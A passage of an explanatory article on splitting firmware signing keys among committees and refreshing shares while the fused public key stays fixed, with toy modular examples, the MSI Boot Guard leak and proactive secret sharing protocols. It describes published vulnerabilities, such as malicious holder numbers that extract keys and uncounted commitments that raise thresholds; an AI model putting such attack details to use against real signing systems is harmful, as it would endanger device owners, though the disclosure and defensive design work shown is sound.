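# Refreshing and Resharing a Split Signing Key While Its Public Key Stays Fixed

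## Shared signing keys and the verification key fixed in a chip

A digital signature is a number attached to a file that shows who approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signer computes it with a private number, the signing key, and anyone can check it with a matching public number, the verification key. Whoever learns the signing key can sign anything, so owners sometimes split a valuable key into shares, each kept by a different person, organisation or machine. A set number of these holders must cooperate to sign. The holders can later replace their shares, or pass the key to other holders, without changing the verification key. This matters most where nobody can change the verification key, as in many computer chips.

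### How a chip checks its firmware

Firmware is the software that a device runs when it powers on, before any operating system. For each release, the manufacturer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other file shares, and signs it. At power-on, a small program in read-only memory recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the verification key. The chip runs the firmware only if the check succeeds, and the firmware can then check the next piece of software in the same way.

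All of this depends on the chip's own copy of the verification key. An attacker who could replace that copy with their own key could sign firmware that passes every check. Many manufacturers therefore store the key in fuses, tiny elements that a factory can set once. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, a guide to the company's Jetson modules for running AI in robots and other devices, states that a fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. A stored value of 1 can become 3 or 5 but not 4, because that would require clearing a bit. Once the factory sets another fuse, the module blocks most later fuse writes.

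Fuses take up space, so chips usually store a hash of the verification key instead of the key itself. On a Jetson module, the hash takes 64 bytes, while the RSA key it represents takes 384. The full key travels with the firmware, and the chip hashes it and compares the result with the fused hash before using the key. A chip that stores the hash of a single key can accept only that key for its entire life, so some designs fuse the hash of a list of keys to provide spares.

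Data-centre AI chips make the same kind of check. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell processors contain a security processor that starts from read-only memory and verifies other firmware before it runs. The driver sends this processor the firmware's location along with a hash, a public key and a signature. A public key that arrives with the firmware proves nothing unless the chip can compare it with a fixed value. It is less clear where Hopper chips keep this value. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, writes that the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and mentions a fused key, but ties it to the chip's identity. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, likewise describe a fused key that is unique to each H100, so it cannot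 be the key that checks firmware on every H100. The fixed value for checking firmware is presumably in fuses or in the read-only memory, neither of which an owner could rewrite.

### What a leak costs when the key is fused

Attackers can't replace a verification key fused into a chip with their own, but the manufacturer can't replace it either if its private half leaks. This happened with Intel Boot Guard, a technology that checks the first firmware a personal computer runs.

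The firmware-security company Binarly describes Boot Guard's chain of verification in *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023). Fuses in the chipset hold the hash of the computer manufacturer's public key. That key verifies a small file, the Key Manifest, which contains the hash of a second public key. The second key verifies another file, the Boot Policy Manifest, which contains the hash of the first block of firmware. Whoever has the private half of the first key can sign a new Key Manifest and replace everything below it in the chain.

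In April 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message attacked MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards. The group claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of data and demanded $4 million, according to Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*. When no payment came, it began to publish the data. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, listed the private keys in the leaked data. Four were Boot Guard keys, affecting 116 MSI devices. Another 27 were keys for signing firmware images, affecting 57 products, and one was an Intel key for device makers, found in 14 devices from different manufacturers.

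The better count of devices for the Boot Guard keys is 116, and the 166 in some accounts looks like a one-digit error. Alex Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, gave 166 in a tweet that TechRadar's *The MSI data breach might have leaked some very important Intel code* quoted, and Binarly repeated it in July 2023. But Duo's *Intel BootGuard, Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak* gave 116 in May 2023, based on Binarly's research, and so did Dark Reading. Matrosov and Pagani's itemised count two years later also has 116.

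Intel told Duo that system manufacturers generate the Boot Guard keys and that these were not Intel's signing keys. In *Chips & Salsa Episode 59*, Intel added that, to its knowledge, none of its production keys had leaked, though some test keys it had given to manufacturers had ended up in production systems. This changes little for the owner of an affected board, since the board accepts whichever key matches its fuses.

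Researchers carried out the attack by signing modified firmware with the leaked keys and installing it on an MSI device, according to Binarly's *Dissecting Intel’s Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* (2023). Security experts disagreed about how serious the threat was. Bud Broomhead, who runs the device-security company Viakoo, told Dark Reading that it was relatively low because an attacker would need so many steps. Richard Hughes, a firmware developer at Red Hat, wrote in GNOME's *MSI and Insecure KMs* that there was "basically no firmware security on most modern MSI hardware now". Binarly's later analysis supports Hughes's view. The archive also held keys for signing update packages, so an attacker with administrator rights could deliver the altered firmware as an apparently official update, without physical access or any further vulnerability. Broomhead's argument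 is weakest when the attacker is the machine's own operator, who already has physical access and administrator rights. An AI chip whose firmware enforced limits on its owner would face such an attacker.

Manufacturers can revoke ordinary image-signing keys that have leaked, though this takes months if not years, according to Kaspersky's *MSI leak*. Nobody can revoke the Boot Guard keys. When Matrosov and Pagani sorted firmware by release date, they still found leaked Boot Guard keys in images from 2025, even after setting aside a fresh leak from that year. They explained in a talk that October that the keys persist because the hardware holds the hash in fuses. An affected board accepts only firmware whose chain begins at that hash. Even a legitimate security update must therefore rely on the compromised key, and the board remains exposed until it goes out of use.

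Other Boot Guard keys have leaked besides MSI's. In 2022 a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub had exposed five keys affecting 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In 2025 two more surfaced in a firmware update package from the laptop maker Clevo, and CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) noted in October that Clevo had announced no public remedy. In all three leaks, somebody had stored the private keys among ordinary files. Binarly observed that most tools for creating Boot Guard keys are designed to read the private key from the file system.

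The standard precaution is a hardware security module, a protected device that signs on request without revealing the key. Intel says it keeps its production keys in such modules. A module would probably have kept MSI's keys out of a stolen archive. But it still puts the whole key under one organisation's control, and states that wanted to control a key jointly would have to agree on whose module to trust.

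### Splitting the key

Shamir's secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, removes the need to store a key in one trusted place. With a t-of-n threshold, any t of the n holders can use the key, but t−1 shares together reveal nothing about it. All the holders at a given time form a committee, and any t of them form a quorum.

The method rests on a fact from school geometry. Two points determine a line and three determine a parabola. In general, t points determine a polynomial of degree t−1, which has the form

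f(X) = s + a₁X + a₂X² + … + aₜ₋₁Xᵗ⁻¹.

The key s is the constant term of a polynomial f, so s = f(0). Whoever sets up the scheme picks the other coefficients at random and gives holder i the share f(i).

For example, suppose the key is 5 and the threshold is 2-of-3, so the polynomial is a line. If the random slope is 3, the line is f(X) = 5 + 3X. Holder 1 receives f(1) = 8, holder 2 receives f(2) = 11 and holder 3 receives f(3) = 14. All arithmetic on keys and shares is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts.

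Holders 1 and 2 can recover the key by computing the slope, 11 − 8 = 3, and subtracting it from 8 to get 5. The general rule multiplies each share by a weight and adds the results. Holder i's weight is the product of j/(j−i) over every other holder j taking part. For holders 1 and 2, the weights are 2/(2−1) = 2 and 1/(1−2) = −1, so the sum is 2·8 − 11 = 5. For holders 1 and 3, they are 3/2 and −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2·9 = 18 leaves remainder 1, so these weights become 10 and 8. The sum is then 10·8 + 8·14 = 192, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 17. The weights depend only on which holders take part, so everyone can compute them in advance.

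Holder 1 learns nothing about the key from the share 8 alone. That share fits a key of 0 with slope 8, a key of 1 with slope 7, and so on through all 17 possible keys, each with exactly one slope. Since the slope was random, the share makes no key more likely than another. This requires working with remainders, because with ordinary whole numbers and a nonnegative slope, Holder 1 could tell from a share of 8 that the key was at most 8.

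The public key is 64 raised to the power of the signing key, 5, this time modulo 103, which gives 93. The number 64 works because its powers modulo 103 repeat every 17 steps, so exponents wrap around at 17, as the keys and shares do. Anyone can recover the signing key from 93 by trying at most 17 exponents. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method on an ordinary computer could finish the search, which makes the public key safe to publish.

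### Signing without assembling the key

If the holders had to rebuild the key for every signature, a thief could steal the whole key from the machine that rebuilt it. A threshold signature avoids this because each holder computes a partial result from one share, and the partial results combine into a signature. Schnorr signatures, one of the simplest kinds of signature, can be made this way.

Suppose holders 1 and 2 sign a firmware release. Holder 1 picks the random number 4 and holder 2 picks 9. Each publishes 64 raised to that number, and the product of the two published values is 64¹³, or 76 modulo 103. Both then hash 76 together with the firmware to get a number that neither controls, say 2. Holder 1 multiplies the share 8 by its weight 2 and by the hash value 2, then adds the random 4 to get 36, or 2 modulo 17. Holder 2 does the same with the share 11, the weight −1 and the random 9,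 and gets −13, or 4 modulo 17. The signature is the pair (76, 6), where 6 is the sum of the two results. Nobody has computed the key, and the random numbers hide the shares from anyone who sees the partial results. Real protocols add safeguards against holders who cheat.

A chip with the public key 93 fixed in it hashes 76 with the firmware, gets 2 again, and tests whether 64⁶ equals 76·93² modulo 103. Both sides equal 81, so the chip accepts the signature. A single signer with the whole key 5 and the random number 13 would have produced the same pair. The signature therefore doesn't show whether one company or a committee holds the key, and the chip needs no new circuits when the arrangement changes. A manufacturer could split a signing key whose public key is already in millions of chips, if the signature algorithm allowed it. The new holders would then have to trust the manufacturer's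 claim that no complete copy survived. With a new key, the holders can generate their shares jointly, so that no complete copy ever exists.

### Refresh, resharing and a new key

A refresh gives the same holders new shares of the same key. In the example, the holders switch to another random line that also passes through 5 at X = 0. New shares replace 8, 11 and 14, while the threshold stays at 2-of-3 and the public key remains 93.

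Resharing gives shares of the same key to a new committee, which may overlap with the old one, and it can change the threshold. To go from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5, the old holders together give each of five new holders a point on a random parabola whose value at X = 0 is still 5. The public key stays 93, so chips already in use continue to accept the committee's signatures.

Generating a new key replaces the 5 itself. If the holders chose 7, the public key would become 64⁷, which is 34 modulo 103, and a chip whose fuses encode 93 would reject everything they signed. Engineers often call this key rotation, though some also use that name loosely for a refresh. A thief who has collected a quorum's shares from the same line can compute the 5, and then only a new key helps, because refreshing or resharing can't make the 5 secret again. With a fused verification key, the holders have to refresh or reshare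 before a thief collects that many shares.

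## An attacker who compromises different holders over time

Without refreshes, a threshold protects a key only if a thief collects fewer shares than the threshold over the key's whole life. A thief who steals a different holder's share from a 5-of-9 committee every two years has a quorum by the tenth year, even if each holder expelled the thief soon after the theft. A refresh makes the stolen shares worthless, provided the thief has fewer than five. The benefit depends mainly on whether the break-ins are separate events and on how reliably holders regain control of their machines.

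### The mobile adversary

In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) studied what cryptographers call a mobile adversary, an attacker who can eventually infect every machine, but only a fixed fraction of them at any one time. Earlier work on shared computation assumed that an attacker could control only a limited set of machines over the system's entire life. Alon, Galil and Yung (1995) explain in *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary* that the mobile model fits ordinary computer networks, where administrators find and clean infected machines while the attacker keeps breaking into new ones.

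Ostrovsky and Yung describe the attacker as a player with a fixed number of pebbles. A pebble on a machine lets the attacker read all its memory and control what it does. The attacker can move the pebbles after every round, but a machine that loses its pebble reboots. It erases its working memory, reloads its program from read-only memory and draws new random numbers. If the machine had no new random numbers, the attacker could predict everything it did next. If the attacker never moves a pebble, nobody detects that the machine under it is compromised.

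The model requires recovery to keep pace with infection. Otherwise the attacker eventually holds every machine at once, and no protocol can help.

### Dividing time into periods

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) applied this idea to a secret split with Shamir's method. The scheme uses a clock shared by all holders to divide time into periods, such as a day or a week. At the start of each period, the holders update the scheme by replacing their shares. The attacker may compromise holders at any time, but at most t−1 of them in one period. For a secret that must last five years, a weekly update cuts the time an attacker has to compromise t holders from five years to one week.

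The earlier example shows why old and new shares don't combine. The key was 5, and the shares 8, 11 and 14 lay on the line 5 + 3X. Suppose an update moves the holders to the line 5 + 7X, which gives them 12, 2 and 9 modulo 17. If a thief took 8 from holder 1 before the update and 2 from holder 2 after it, the line through those two points would give a key of 14 instead of 5. The two shares don't rule out any of the 17 possible keys, because each key fits them with one slope before the update and one after it.

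A thief who is inside holder 1's machine during the update gets both 8 and 12. The thief can combine the 8 with any other old share and the 12 with any other new share. In the model, a holder compromised during an update therefore counts as compromised in both adjacent periods. In a 5-of-9 committee, where the limit is four per period, two compromises during an update leave room for only two more in each adjacent period. When an entirely new committee takes over, no holder has both an old and a new share, so the limit applies to each committee separately, as Falk, Noble and Rabin explain in *Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication*.

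Cryptographers still use this model. *Pivot* (2026), a protocol for splitting a different type of key, allows an attacker to compromise fewer than t holders per period and requires honest holders to erase their old shares. If holders kept their old shares, an attacker could compromise them over several periods and still collect t shares from the same period.

### Keeping the key secret and keeping it usable

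An attacker may want to steal the key or to stop the committee from using it. A t-of-n committee keeps its key secret if the attacker compromises at most t−1 holders in any period. It can still sign if at most n−t holders are missing or hostile. These two limits add up to n−1, so if n is fixed, raising t by one lets the committee tolerate one more compromised holder when protecting the key, but one fewer missing or hostile holder when signing. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a report for the US standards agency NIST, gives the extreme example of a 3-of-3 committee, which keeps its key secret from an attacker with two shares but cannot sign if a single holder is absent.

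Herzberg and colleagues wanted the key to stay both secret and usable against the same attacker. If t−1 holders are hostile, t honest ones must remain, so the committee needs at least 2t−1 members and the attacker must control fewer than half of them. They also treat crashes and power failures as compromises, so a holder who is offline for repairs counts toward that limit. Tasdighi and Alléaume (2026) note in *Evaluating DV/CV-QKD Architectures for SAFE Long-Term Secure Storage* that many long-term storage systems set the threshold at a bare majority to balance the two aims.

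For seven holders, a bare majority is 4-of-7, and three hostile holders can then neither recover the key nor block signatures. A 5-of-7 committee keeps its key secret even after four compromises, but three holders can block every signature. States might want that power, since it gives any three of them a veto over new firmware, though the veto would also cover urgent security fixes.

Three of the seven holders can block signing permanently by destroying their shares, if no copies exist. The other four can never sign again, and a chip that accepts only this key can never receive another update. An attacker could also destroy the shares one at a time over several years, so the 1995 protocol restores lost or altered shares at each update. It identifies the wrong shares by majority vote, so four hostile holders out of seven would outvote the other three. To withstand four hostile holders in every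 respect, a committee needs at least nine members, with five required to sign (5-of-9).

### Ten years with and without refresh

Suppose each holder in a 5-of-9 committee has a 1% chance of compromise in any quarter, independently of the others. The 1% is only for illustration. A holder gets through all forty quarters of a decade untouched with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The chance p of at least one compromise is therefore about 33%. The chance that this happens to five or more of the nine is

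C(9,5)·p⁵(1−p)⁴ + C(9,6)·p⁶(1−p)³ + … + p⁹ ≈ 14%,

where C(9,5) = 126 is the number of ways to pick five holders from nine. Without refresh, a thief who keeps every stolen share then has the key.

If the holders refresh every quarter, the thief must reach five of them in the same quarter. With p = 1%, the same formula gives about 1.2 in 100 million per quarter. Over forty quarters this adds up to about 5 in 10 million.

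A single holder of the whole key would face a 33% risk over the decade, so even without refresh the committee is safer at first. But p passes 50% after about 17 years, and from then on the committee is more likely than the single holder to have lost the key. After 30 years the probabilities are about 90% for the committee and 70% for the single holder. A committee gives an attacker more targets, and with enough time the attacker compromises most of them. Brandão and colleagues note that this reversal is well known in the study of fault tolerance.

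The low figure for quarterly refresh also assumes that every compromised holder regains control before the next refresh. A thief who is still in a holder's machine reads the new share when it arrives. If no holder ever expels a thief, quarterly refresh achieves nothing and the risk returns to 14%.

Holders can't rely on noticing the thief, either. Herzberg and colleagues assume that administrators reboot a machine as soon as they detect an attack, but a thief who only copies a share causes no misbehaviour for the other holders to see. In Falk and colleagues' model, every refresh begins with a reboot, even if no one suspects a break-in, so a thief who wants to stay must break in again each period. In *Proactive Security*, Canetti, Gennaro and colleagues (1997) count this as a benefit in itself, because an attacker must either give up control or stay active and risk detection.

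### When holders share a flaw

The calculation multiplies small probabilities together, which is valid only if the break-ins are independent. If all nine holders run the same operating system, one flaw in it can let an attacker into all nine machines. Brandão and colleagues warn that an attacker who finds such a flaw may compromise every holder with negligible extra effort, making the committee no safer than a single machine. Sharing a hardware design, a building or a password can also make break-ins dependent.

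Even a rare flaw shared by all the holders poses far more risk than the independent break-ins in the earlier calculation. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each quarter that an attacker finds and exploits a flaw common to all nine holders. Over ten years the risk is about 4%, roughly 80,000 times the risk from independent break-ins with quarterly refresh. Refreshing more often barely helps, because an attack that takes an hour fits inside any practical refresh period. AI systems that find flaws and write working attacks make this worse, since an attacker can use one discovery against every holder before any of them has installed a fix.

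A reboot is also a weaker remedy than the pebble model suggests, because it reloads the same program with the same flaw and the attacker can return by the same route. Brandão and colleagues note that a recovering machine may need some different component to prevent this.

Holders are better protected if they use different systems from the start. Suppose the nine holders use three unrelated systems, with three holders on each, and each system has its own 0.1% chance per quarter of a flaw that an attacker finds and uses. One flaw then yields only three shares, so in the same quarter the thief also needs either a flaw in a second system or two separate break-ins among the other six holders. With the earlier 1% chance for separate break-ins, the risk over ten years falls from 4% to about 3 in 10,000. This benefit requires that no single product run on t or more of the committee's machines.

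Nine governments would probably use different computers and guard them differently. But they might all run the same threshold signing program, because their machines have to follow the same protocol, and a flaw in that program would expose all nine despite their other differences. Separately written versions would reduce this danger, but there would be more code to check.

Five allied governments could also pool their shares and obtain the key without any break-in. Rebooting a holder's machine would not end its own government's access to the share.

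### How long a period should last

If break-ins are independent, shortening the time between refreshes steeply reduces the risk. The table uses the same 5-of-9 committee and the same rate of compromise, and assumes that holders expel any attacker at each refresh.

| Time between refreshes | Chance of losing the key within ten years |
|---|---|
| No refresh | 14% |
| One year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three months | 5 in 10 million |
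| One month | 6 in 1 billion |

Halving the period cuts the chance of five compromises in one period by a factor of about 32 but doubles the number of periods, so the total risk falls by a factor of about 16. With a threshold of 3, it would fall by a factor of only about 4.

Falk and colleagues instead start from the attacker's speed. If an attacker needs a month to compromise each holder, compromising five takes about five months, so a quarterly refresh leaves some margin. They also point out that a protocol that tolerates fewer compromises per period can be just as safe if it uses few enough resources to run more often. This matters for very large committees, but with nine holders the messages take almost no effort, and most of the work is checking and cleaning the machines.

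Published suggestions for how often to refresh the shares differ widely. Canetti and colleagues propose a daily refresh for a certification authority, which signs other people's public keys and whose servers are in constant use. They also report that Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory with early versions of such software, saw multilateral treaties as one of its first uses. Tasdighi and Alléaume, who write about archives that must stay secret for decades, measure the time between refreshes in years.

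A firmware key is more like the archive, because its holders may sign only a few times a year and can keep their shares offline in between. A daily refresh would require them to bring the shares out every day, and a single compromise during an update exposes shares from two periods. Refreshing every few months, perhaps whenever the committee meets to sign a release, seems better. If break-ins are independent, the risk at that pace is already tiny, and removing shared flaws would reduce the total risk far more than refreshing more often.

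No refresh can undo the theft of a full quorum's shares, so starting late leaves a lasting risk. At the rates used here, the chance of such a theft is about 1.3% for a committee that runs for its first five years without refresh. The committee might not find out about the theft, because the thief's signatures would look exactly like its own.

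## Refreshing the shares of an unchanged committee

To refresh its shares, a committee needs a new polynomial that still equals the key at X = 0. A trusted dealer could choose one and hand out its values, but the dealer would have to know the key. The 1995 protocol of Herzberg and colleagues needs no dealer, because the holders can shift the old polynomial without knowing it.

### Adding polynomials that are zero at X = 0

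Each holder picks a random polynomial of degree t−1 whose constant term is zero, and privately sends every other holder j the polynomial's value at X = j. Each holder then adds the values it received, and its own polynomial's value at its own index, to its old share. The total is its new share, and it erases everything else.

Adding the values of several polynomials at one position gives the value of their sum there. The new shares therefore lie on the sum of the old polynomial and all the contributions. Since every contribution is zero at X = 0, the key, which is the value at that point, does not change.

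In the example, the shares 8, 11 and 14 lie on the line 5 + 3X. Suppose holder 1 contributes 4X, holder 2 contributes 9X and holder 3 contributes 2X. Each column of the table adds up to a new share modulo 17.

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Value of 4X | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Value of 9X | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Value of 2X | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| New share | 6 | 7 | 8 |

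The contributions add up to 15X, so the line becomes 5 + 18X, which is 5 + X modulo 17. Holders 1 and 2 still get the key from their new shares, because 2·6 − 7 = 5. A thief who combines holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one gets 2·8 − 7 = 9, which is not the key.

The new line is random even if only one holder chose its contribution at random. Suppose holders 1 and 3 chose badly, or conspired, and together contribute 6X. If holder 2's slope is equally likely to be any of the 17 possible values, the total slope is too, because adding 6 only shifts the values. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, likewise proved that when several people choose a secret by adding up their numbers, one random number makes the sum random, provided fewer than t of the others conspire.

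In the 1995 protocol, all holders contribute because nobody knows which of them are honest. In *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, Chen and Lindell have only t holders contribute. An attacker controls at most t−1 holders, so at least one contributor is honest.

A hostile holder can wait for the others' messages before choosing a contribution, and so influence the new polynomial. The committee could prevent this by making everyone fix their contributions in advance. Chen and Lindell omit that step because adding a polynomial the attacker knows to a random one the attacker doesn't know reveals nothing.

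### Commitments that expose a wrong contribution

The simple version works only if every holder follows the rules. If holder 1 contributed 1 + 4X instead of 4X, the shared key would become 6 and its public key 64⁶, which is 81 modulo 103. A chip with 93 in its fuses would reject everything the committee signed. The holders would already have erased their old shares. With numbers of realistic size, only holder 1 would know how much to subtract to restore the old key, and could demand payment for revealing that number.

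Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, had already solved a similar problem. A dealer who splits a secret might hand out inconsistent shares, and earlier checks required the dealer and recipients to exchange more messages. Feldman had the dealer publish extra numbers so that each recipient could check their share alone. One use he had in mind was splitting a secret among an entire nation, where the dealer can't exchange messages with every recipient.

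The extra numbers are commitments. Holder 1, who contributes 4X, publishes 64⁴, which is 61 modulo 103. Only one slope from 0 to 16 gives 61, so holder 1 can't later claim a different one. With numbers of realistic size, a commitment is as safe to publish as a public key. Holder 2 should receive 4·2 = 8, and checks this by comparing 64⁸ with 61², which are both 13. Holder 3 receives 12 and finds that 64¹² and 61³ are both 72.

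For a higher threshold, a holder publishes one commitment for each coefficient. If the contribution is a₁X + a₂X² + … + aₜ₋₁Xᵗ⁻¹, the commitments are Cₘ = gᵃᵐ, where g plays the part of 64. Holder j, who receives the value u, checks that

gᵘ = C₁^j · C₂^(j²) · … · Cₜ₋₁^(jᵗ⁻¹).

The right-hand side has no factor for a constant term, so a polynomial passes the check at every position only if its constant term is zero. Chen and Lindell make this requirement explicit: holders also publish a commitment to the constant term, and everyone stops unless it equals g⁰.

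A cheat who used 1 + 4X would have to send 9 to holder 2, who would find that 64⁹ is 8, not 13. Publishing 76 instead of 61 would satisfy holder 2, because 76² is 8. But holder 3 would receive 13 and find that 64¹³ is 76, while 76³ is 93. No commitment would satisfy both holders. In general, a polynomial with the wrong constant can match a correct one at no more than t−1 positions, so if t honest holders check, at least one of them finds the mismatch. This is one reason the 1995 protocol requires t honest holders, not just fewer than t hostile ones.

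Commitments also keep the public record up to date. The commitment to the old slope, 3, was 64³ = 9. Multiplying it by the three new commitments, 61, 8 and 79, gives 64, the commitment to the new slope, 1. The commitment to the constant is the public key, 93, which does not change. Anyone with the published messages can therefore confirm that the new shares still belong to the key in the chip. *Pivot* updates its commitments in the same way, although it uses different mathematics to resist quantum computers.

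Software must also count the commitments. Trail of Bits, a security company, found that several programs for threshold signing did not do this during key generation, so one malicious participant could secretly raise the number of holders needed to use the key (*Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes*, 2024). A refresh has the same weakness. If holder 1 contributed 4X + X² and published two commitments instead of one, every individual check would succeed. The new shares would be 7, 11 and 0, on the parabola 5 + X + X². Two holders could no longer sign, so the 2-of-3 committee would have become 3-of-3 without the other holders' agreement. If the contribution included X³, even all three holders together could not sign.

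A refresh requires little communication. In a 5-of-9 committee, each holder publishes four commitments and sends eight values, so the whole refresh involves 36 commitments and 72 values, or a few kilobytes with the usual 32-byte numbers.

### Pedersen's alternative

Feldman's commitments hide the contributions only from people who can't compute the exponents. Pedersen's commitments hide them from everyone, whatever their computing power.

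Pedersen's scheme needs a second base besides 64, chosen so that nobody knows which power of 64 it is. Suppose it is 9. To commit to the slope 4, holder 1 picks a random number, such as 2, and publishes 64⁴·9², which is 100 modulo 103. Since 64⁷·9¹ is also 100 modulo 103, the slope could equally be 7. Each of the 17 possible slopes matches exactly one random number, so the commitment makes no slope more likely than another.

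However, Pedersen's scheme lets a sender cheat if they know that 9 is 64³, which anyone can find out in such a small example. They could present 100 as a commitment to either 4 or 7, and so send inconsistent values. Unlimited computing power would let an attacker cheat under Pedersen's scheme and read the contributions under Feldman's. Pedersen proved that no scheme can avoid both weaknesses if only the person distributing the shares sends messages. The values also take twice the space under Pedersen's scheme, because each is sent with a second value that the recipient needs for the check.

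The stronger secrecy of Pedersen's version adds little for a signing key. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could use recorded Feldman commitments to bring old stolen shares up to date, but the same machine could compute the signing key directly from the public key. Chen and Lindell make a related point about Feldman's scheme, which critics often fault for publishing g raised to the shared secret. When the secret is a signing key, that number is the public key, which has to be public anyway. Pedersen's version makes more sense for a secret with no public counterpart, such as the key to an encrypted archive. Herzberg and colleagues say that their protocol works with either version, and that Pedersen's makes the security proofs simpler and stronger.

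### Settling accusations

Only the recipient knows when a check fails. If holder 2 complains that holder 1 sent a 9 where the commitment requires an 8, holder 1 may have cheated or holder 2 may be lying. The other holders can't tell which, because they can't read the message.

So that the holders can settle this dispute, the 1995 protocol has each of them broadcast one signed message containing the commitments and all the values, with each value encrypted for its recipient. Everyone therefore has the encrypted value from holder 1 to holder 2, though only holder 2 can decrypt it. If holder 2 makes an accusation, holder 1 has to reveal the value and the random numbers used to encrypt it. The others check that repeating the encryption gives the same result and that the revealed value matches the commitment. If both checks succeed, holder 2 lied. If either fails, or holder 1 doesn't respond,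 holder 1 is at fault.

Revealing the value does not harm the committee, because either the accusation was false and the attacker, who already controlled holder 2, had seen the value, or it was true and the others discard holder 1's contribution.

Some faults need no such hearing because everyone can see them, such as when a holder sends no message, two conflicting signed messages, or one with the wrong period number. Once the holders have dealt with all the faults, the honest ones have identical lists of offenders and leave out the offenders' contributions. Without holder 1's 4X, the line in the example would become 5 + 14X and the shares 2, 16 and 13, which still give the key 5. Herzberg and colleagues' protocol also reports the offenders to the administrators.

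This procedure requires t honest holders, but a 5-of-7 committee with four hostile members has only three. Chen and Lindell, working at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, designed a protocol for such cases. It protects the key from any t−1 hostile holders, even if they are a majority, and works for thresholds up to n-of-n. Contributors must prove that they know the polynomial behind their commitments, and all participants compare the commitments they received. An honest holder stops if anything is wrong.

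The drawback is that a single hostile holder can make every refresh fail. The old shares then stay in force, and a thief has more time to collect them. *Pivot* reduces the problem by identifying whoever sent a bad contribution, so the committee can start again with a different quorum. Governments that shared a key would need at least this kind of identification, because otherwise any member could keep blocking the refresh and deny it.

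People who keep their shares offline can find it hard to be available at the same time. In Chen and Lindell's protocol, each participant connects twice, once to send a contribution and later to check what the others sent. The remaining holders can stay offline and collect their new shares afterwards. The participants encrypt those shares in a form that anyone can check without decrypting, so that an absent holder doesn't discover a bad share months later. For refreshes, which happen more often than other operations, Chen and Lindell also describe a version in which most holders connect only once. It relies on a few machines that are always online, at least one of which must be honest.

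### Finding and restoring damaged shares

A refresh can't repair a share that is already wrong. If a disk fault or an intruder has changed holder 3's share, adding correct values to it produces another wrong share. Holders can also lose a share when they reboot or replace a machine. The 1995 protocol therefore checks for damaged or lost shares and restores them before each refresh.

To detect altered shares, every holder keeps a list of g raised to each holder's share. After the refresh in the example, the shares are 6, 7 and 8, and the list reads 81, 34 and 13. The holders broadcast their signed lists and accept the version that most of them sent. A holder needs a new share if its entry for itself in its own list differs from that version. If an intruder had changed holder 3's share to 9, that entry would be 64⁹ = 8 instead of 13.

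The other holders can compute the missing share, because t shares determine the whole polynomial. On a line, the value at 3 is twice the value at 2 minus the value at 1, so holder 3's share is 2·7 − 6 = 8. But if holders 1 and 2 sent their shares to holder 3, it could also compute the key. Chen and Lindell point out that sending only the two terms of the sum, 14 and −6, has the same problem, because holder 3 knows the weights and can divide them out.

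Herzberg and colleagues solve the problem by changing where the added polynomials are zero. In a refresh, the holders add random polynomials that are zero at X = 0, which changes the shares but preserves the key. To restore holder 3's share, they temporarily add random polynomials that are zero at X = 3. This preserves holder 3's share and changes the values everywhere else, including at X = 0.

Suppose holder 1 picks 2(X−3) and holder 2 picks 4(X−3), and they send each other the values as in a refresh. The sum is 6(X−3), which is 5 at X = 1 and 11 at X = 2, modulo 17. Holder 1 adds 5 to its share of 6 and gets 11. Holder 2 adds 11 to its share of 7 and gets 1. They send these masked shares to holder 3, who computes its own share as 2·1 − 11 = −9, which is 8 modulo 17. If holder 3 tried to compute the key from the masked shares, it would get 2·11 − 1 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17, a random number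 independent of the real key.

Holder 3 can check the restored share against the public commitments. The new line, 5 + X, has the commitments 93 and 64, and 93·64³ and 64⁸ both equal 13. If a helper had sent a false value, these two numbers would differ. In the full version of the protocol, the helpers also publish commitments to their random polynomials, so the committee can identify a dishonest helper.

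The same calculation would give the polynomial's value at any position, including X = 0, where the value is the key, so helpers must check whose share they are restoring. A similar oversight exposed keys in a library from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and in most of the library's active offshoots. *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (Trail of Bits, 2021) reports that an attacker could steal other users' keys by choosing a malicious identification number when key generation or resharing began. In the example, that number would be 17. A program that rejects only a holder number of 0 would accept 17, but 17 equals 0 modulo 17, so "holder 17" would receive the key as its share.

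A hostile majority would win the vote on which shares are wrong, so a committee could also store every period's signed commitments outside the holders' machines, for example in print. The archive would grow by only a few kilobytes a quarter, and any honest holder could use it to show that its share was correct.

### Attacks on refresh protocols

Researchers tried several times to extend the technique of adding polynomials that are zero at X = 0 to other kinds of secret sharing, but these attempts failed. They had expected the extension to be easy because the technique looks so simple. One of the attacks on the failed schemes also affects the 1995 protocol.

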